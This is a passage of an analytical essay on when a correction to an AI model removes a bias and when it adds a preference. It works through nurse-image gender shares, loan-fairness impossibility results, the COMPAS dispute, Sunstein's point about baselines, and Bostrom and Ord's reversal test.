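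The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, and people, especially Republicans, perceived them as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Respondents read different text, so this was not a framing effect, and it did not depend on anyone announcing that a bias was gone. *Can AI Debias the News? (2026)* tested something similar with news and found that debiased text increased trust in headlines and people's openness to an article's perspective. The gain in trust was smaller among liberals, who noticed no significant change in bias against their own side.

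The setup that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used could also test whether the description of a correction changes people's judgment. Researchers would show everyone the same answer, tell half of them that the developer had removed political bias from the model and the other half that the developer had trained it to be balanced, and ask whether the answer was fair. If about half of people would call it fair, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people per description, or 3,200 in total, compared with 10,007 in the slant study. Everyone would also need to read the instruction the developer actually gave the model, because otherwise participants could reasonably treat the word "removed" as evidence that the model had been biased.

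## When a correction removes a distortion and when it adds a preference

An experiment on wording could show which description of a correction people accept, but not which one is true. A developer can fairly claim to have removed a distortion if the change brings the model's outputs closer to a target set independently of the person making the change.

The test follows from what people ordinarily mean by bias. *Bias* (Kelly, 2022) defines objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The book's simplest example is a coin, which people call biased because they know how often a fair coin lands heads. Without that standard, 60 heads in 100 tosses would give them no reason to call the coin biased.

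The target for a correction has to be chosen independently of the result, because otherwise any change could be said to remove a distortion. For example, a developer could cut the share of women in its pictures of nurses from 98% to 70% and then announce that 70% is the right share.

A government survey counts nurses without consulting any AI company, so no developer can change the figure to suit its model. But the developer still chooses to use that figure rather than another, so the correction is not fully independent of the developer. Anyone can check the claim "our pictures are now closer to the American workforce". To claim "our pictures are now less biased", the developer also needs a reason why the pictures should match the workforce.

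### Factual, statistical and normative targets

A factual target is the true answer to a question, such as an applicant's real income. R1 1776 moved toward one when it stopped evading questions about the killings in Beijing in 1989. A statistical target is a measured fact about a population, such as the share of nurses who are women or how well people with a given test score later do the job. The 5 points moved scores closer to a statistical target if the hiring test was faulty, and further from it if the test was accurate. A normative target is a view of how the outputs should be.

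A model can meet one kind of target and miss another, as the hypothetical bank's model did when it learned from accurate records of an unequal history. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) summarizes Danks and London's distinction between statistical, legal and moral bias, and notes that correcting one kind may leave the others in place.

People often treat a statistic about a population as a standard for a model's outputs without noticing that they have done so. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) calls the description of a population a "reference" and uses "target" for what a model's outputs ought to look like. To get from a reference to a target, a developer has to decide what the pictures are for, what counts as one output, whose representation matters and why, how to divide the pictures among those people, and how to turn all this into a score. A developer who just uses the workforce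 figure as the target has still taken a position on each of these questions.

### The pictures of nurses

Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 3,000 portraits of nurses with six image models and five wordings of the prompt, and every portrait showed a woman. Women made up 87.3% of American registered nurses in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Suppose a model shows women in 98% of its pictures of nurses. One developer retrains it to show women in 87% of them, and another to show women in 50%.

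| Share of pictures showing women | Distance from the US workforce (87%) | Distance from equal numbers (50%) | Chance that the picture matches the sex of a randomly chosen US nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (original) | 11 points | 48 points | 86% |
| 87% | 0 points | 37 points | 77% |
| 50% | 37 points | 0 points | 50% |

The move to 87% brings the pictures closer to both the workforce and equal numbers, so people who favor either target can accept it. They disagree about the move to 50%. If the target is the workforce, that move replaces an error of 11 points with one of 37 in the other direction, so the developer has added a distortion. If the target is equal numbers, it removes the whole distortion, while the move to 87% removes less than a quarter of it.

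The last column shows why "accurate" needs to be defined. If each picture is a guess about one nurse, the best strategy is to always show a woman, which would be right 87% of the time. Both corrections make the model worse on that measure. A developer that wants to match the workforce has to say that it is judging the whole set of pictures, not each picture as a guess.

Factual accuracy matters here only if the user asks for real people, such as Florence Nightingale or the staff of a particular ward on a particular day.

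A 50% target can also be statistical, since about half of the world's people are women, as under OpenAI's 2022 rule for DALL-E 2. Another developer might choose 50% because it thinks children should see that men can be nurses. The pictures would be the same, but the second developer has a normative target and would keep it whatever the census showed.

Even people who agree to match the workforce have to choose a job category. The choice matters little for nurses, since women are 86.9% of nursing assistants and 90.5% of nurse practitioners, but it matters a great deal for cleaners. In 2025 women were 36.2% of American janitors and building cleaners and 86.4% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. If a model shows women in 60% of its pictures of "a cleaner", a developer could raise or lower that share and cite official figures either way. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used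 a blended figure of 46% and advised caution in reading it.

### How researchers choose between the targets

Researchers who test image generators have not agreed on a target either. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) treats a significant departure from equal numbers as gender bias, so a model that matched the nursing workforce exactly would count as biased. Gupta and Brown measure the distance from both 50% and the workforce share. In their test, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed women in 55% of its pictures of teachers, which is 5 points above an equal split but 19 points below the workforce figure they used.

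*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) also compared models against both a 50% split and American labor data, and a different model did best on each. Amazon's Nova Canvas had the best "Fairness Score", which measures closeness to 50%. It showed men in 64% of its pictures of mostly male professions, although men hold about 81% of those jobs in the United States. Google's Imagen 4 Fast came closest to the labor data, exaggerating the imbalance between the sexes by 0.6% on a combined measure.

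The 0.6% is misleading, though. In pictures of mostly male professions, Imagen 4 Fast showed men 88% of the time, compared with 81% in the workforce. In pictures of mostly female professions, it showed men 24% of the time, compared with 17%. Both times, it overrepresented men by about seven points. The combined measure counts the first error as exaggerating the imbalance and the second as reducing it, so the two nearly cancel. A developer could cite the 0.6% as proof that it had removed a distortion, even though the model was wrong in both categories. Whoever sets the target should therefore also specify how to measure the distance to it.

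Technical methods do not favor any of these targets. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one training procedure that can push a model toward either a real-world distribution or an even one. The paper says the target must depend on the application. It suggests real-world figures for uses such as medical diagnostics but warns that they can reinforce inequities in other uses.

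### Fairness measures that cannot hold together

Image generators can hit any single target exactly, but when a model makes predictions about people, it may be mathematically impossible to meet every reasonable target a developer wants at once. The invented bank has this problem. Of 1,000 applicants in each group, 700 in Group A and 500 in Group B would repay a loan. The table gives three versions of the bank's model, with Group A's figure first. The first two are the original and retrained models, with some details filled in. In the third, the bank tightens its standard for Group B until approved borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate.

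| | Original model | Equal approvals | Equal repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 620 / 500 | **560 / 560** | 620 / 360 |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | **80% / 80%** | 74% / 86% | 80% / 65% |
| Approval rate among people who would not | **20% / 20%** | 13% / 26% | 20% / 7% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 90% / 80% | 93% / 77% | **90% / 90%** |

Each version equalizes the figures shown in bold and leaves the groups unequal in other rows. In the original model, 10% of Group A's approved borrowers default and 20% of Group B's do. When the bank removes that gap in the third version, reliable borrowers in Group B have a 65% chance of a loan, while equally reliable borrowers in Group A have an 80% chance.

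Better engineering cannot fill in all the rows equally unless the predictions become perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why. In the bank's terms, let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *V* the share of approved borrowers who repay, *T* the approval rate among people who would repay, and *F* the approval rate among people who would not:

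$$F = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-V}{V} \times T$$

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is 7/3 for Group A and 1 for Group B. If the bank makes *V* and *T* the same for both groups, *F* has to be more than twice as high in Group A. The bank can equalize any two of the three quantities, but the third will then differ between the groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

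- Among people in either group to whom the model gives a 30% chance, about 30% should turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative should also have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of positive cases). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. The bank would meet the second exception if 600 people in each group would repay. The original error rates would then give 560 approvals in each group, and the groups would match in every row.

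Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed the tool, answered that defendants labeled high risk reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Both claims could be correct because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones in the data reoffended, so a high-risk label that implied the same chance of reoffending for both races had to produce unequal error rates, and both were.

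A developer who says "we removed a disparity" and a critic who says the developer created one may therefore both be telling the truth. The mathematics doesn't imply that every measure is equally good. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A bank worried about defaults has reason to care most about the last row of the table, while a reliable applicant has reason to care about the second.

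The result also depends on the base rates being accurate. Courts usually learn of a new offense through an arrest, so if the police arrest one group more readily, as in the expert argument against race-blind risk tools, part of the gap between 51% and 39% is measurement error. Correcting that error would remove a distortion relative to a factual target and reduce the conflict between the measures.

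### Existing distributions as a baseline

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that leaving things as they are is also a choice of target. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state limit on bakers' working hours. On Sunstein's account, the justices took the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as neutral, so they saw leaving it alone as inaction and changing it as favoritism. But that distribution depended partly on property and contract law, which governments had also made.

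When the Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), it described the lack of one as "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". If a living wage is the baseline, the absence of a minimum wage law favored those employers.

The history is open to dispute. A later article, *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, examines whether the justices saw the common law as part of nature, whether they were trying to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and whether the Court abandoned *Lochner* because it recognized a mistake about baselines. Some historians think the justices were enforcing an older rule against laws that favored one class over another. Sunstein's point about baselines can still be right even if the justices had other reasons for their decisions.

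In the nurse example, the argument counts against the original model. Its 98% figure came from the pictures and training methods the developer had chosen, though nobody had decided that 98% was right. The attorneys general made a similar point when they told the FTC that developers shape a model at every stage. The argument also counts against treating 87% as neutral, because that figure partly reflects how schools, employers and families have treated men who considered nursing. A developer who copies it has chosen to reproduce the results of that treatment.

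This does not show that 50% is correct. Sunstein's argument removes a defense of the status quo but does not support any alternative, and it applies to reformers as well. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a model that consistently favors rights, inclusion and harm reduction may reflect a particular moral outlook, and that calling its answers unbiased would make that outlook the neutral baseline for everyone else.

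A correction does not always add a preference. For example, someone can fix a false income figure without taking a view on how society should distribute income.

### Expectations, procedures and law as baselines

A normative target arguably doesn't always need a complete theory of justice behind it. If it did, few developers could honestly claim to have removed anything beyond a factual or statistical error. People often settle smaller questions by asking what users expect, what the parties agreed or what the law requires. Each of these can supply a baseline, though for a narrower claim than "we removed bias".

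Expectations work well when a product has a clear aim. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) judges a system by whether values outside its aim affect its results. If a hiring system aims to rank applicants by qualification, it becomes less neutral when racism changes the ranking, and also when a concern for social justice does. Applying this test doesn't require a theory of justice. The paper doesn't treat neutrality as good or fair in itself, so an employer could still have a good reason to depart from it.

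An image generator has no single aim like this. One user wants pictures of nurses for an article about today's hospitals, and another wants them for recruiting men to a nursing school. If the prompt mentions the purpose, the developer can aim for that. If the prompt is only "a nurse", users probably expect different things, partly because of the pictures they have already seen. Someone who has seen very few pictures of male nurses may find 98% women natural partly because of the pattern in dispute.

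A procedure such as a vote can help when expectations conflict. Suppose a hospital's staff vote that 70% of the nurses pictured in its brochures should be women. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) could carry this out by dividing the pictures among more specific prompts, so that 70 of every 100 prompts specify a woman and 30 a man, whatever the model tends to produce. The target is independent of the developer, and the hospital can truthfully say that it removed a departure from what its staff had agreed. However, the vote does not show that 70% is the correct share. It also loses much of its value if the developer chose the voters or wrote the question.

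The law has more authority than a vote by a hospital's staff, and Kleinberg and colleagues mention that the law sometimes requires equal selection rates. A bank under such a rule could call its unequal approval rates a violation and say that retraining its model removes that violation.

But China's criteria for chatbots are also independent of the companies that must follow them. A developer that trains a model to say that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times" moves the model's answers closer to an official target. The developer can say it has removed a breach of the Chinese rules, but not an error about Taiwan. An independent target can still be bad, so a developer's claim to have corrected a model is clear only if the developer names the target.

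### Reversing a change in the defaults

Once nobody can defend a model's current behavior simply as neutral, people who oppose changing it need another reason to keep it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check whether they have one. Its test reverses the direction of the proposed change, unlike the test of the same name in the hiring cases, which swaps the groups.

Bostrom and Ord wrote about opposition to raising human intelligence. Many people think that raising it would have bad results, and would presumably think the same about lowering it. This commits them to the view that the present level is better than any level close to it. Few values of a quantity can be better than all the values near them, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden on these people to explain why the present level is one of the few. If they cannot, they may prefer it only because it already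 exists.

In the nurse example, the quantity is the share of women in the model's default pictures, currently 98%. Someone who thinks that both lowering it to 95% and raising it to 100% would make things worse needs to explain why 98% is better than either. They could defend 87% because it matches the workforce, or 50% because it treats the sexes equally, but neither reason supports 98%, which is an accident of training.

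They might still meet the burden. Bostrom and Ord accept that an existing value can be good because some process selected for it, and a developer might have settled on 98% after long testing with users. They also accept the cost of switching as a reason to keep a value, as in the American reluctance to adopt the metric system. Risk is another reason. Gemini's pictures of diverse Nazi soldiers show that changing a default can go wrong in ways its designers did not foresee.

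Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, to account for the drawbacks of switching. It can be adapted to pictures of surgeons. About 26% of surgeons in the United States are women. Suppose a model shows women in 10% of its pictures of surgeons, and the developer sees no reason to raise the figure. A faulty batch of new training data then threatens to cut it to 5%, so the developer adds an instruction that holds it at 10%. Later someone removes the faulty data, and with the instruction still in place, the figure rises to 15%. If the developer sees no need to delete the instruction and return to 10%, there was probably never a good reason to keep the figure at 10%.

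The reversal test is less informative when the proposed change is large, as Bostrom and Ord accept. Someone can oppose moving from 98% to either 50% or 100% without being attached to 98%, because they may think the best value lies between 50% and 98%.

They also leave out moral limits that do not depend on results. For example, a person may believe that a developer should never assign a sex to people in pictures, whatever the effect. The test does not address this anticlassification objection.

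### The same outputs with different purposes or authority

The distinction between removing a distortion and adding a preference is clearest when everyone accepts the target, as with an applicant's true income. It also holds for statistical targets, as long as the developer names the population. When the target is equal numbers of male and female nurses, or equal loan approvals, the correction removes a distortion only in the view of people who accept that target. A developer who sets such a target could say, "We moved from 98% to 50% because we think unspecified pictures should show men and women equally." This wording presents the correction as adding a preference, so people can see what they would need to dispute.

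A correction that removes a distortion can produce the same outputs as one that adds a preference, but the developer's purpose affects what it does next. Suppose two companies both show women in 87% of their pictures of nurses. One chose that figure to match the workforce, and the other chose it because customers liked the mix. If men later make up 20% of nurses, the first company will lower its figure to 80% and the second will leave it alone. Only the first was correcting a statistical distortion, although nobody could have known that from the pictures alone. Purpose can also determine whether an act is lawful, as when an employer chooses a test in order to screen out Black applicants.

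It also matters who chooses the proportion of men and women. A nursing school that shows equal numbers of each in its brochure is deciding how to present itself. A developer that makes 50% the default is choosing for everyone who types "a nurse" without specifying, although they can still ask for a man or a woman or use another product. If a government ordered the same default everywhere, they could no longer switch to a product with a different one. Someone could accept the 50% target and approve of every picture, and still deny that the government should be the one to choose.
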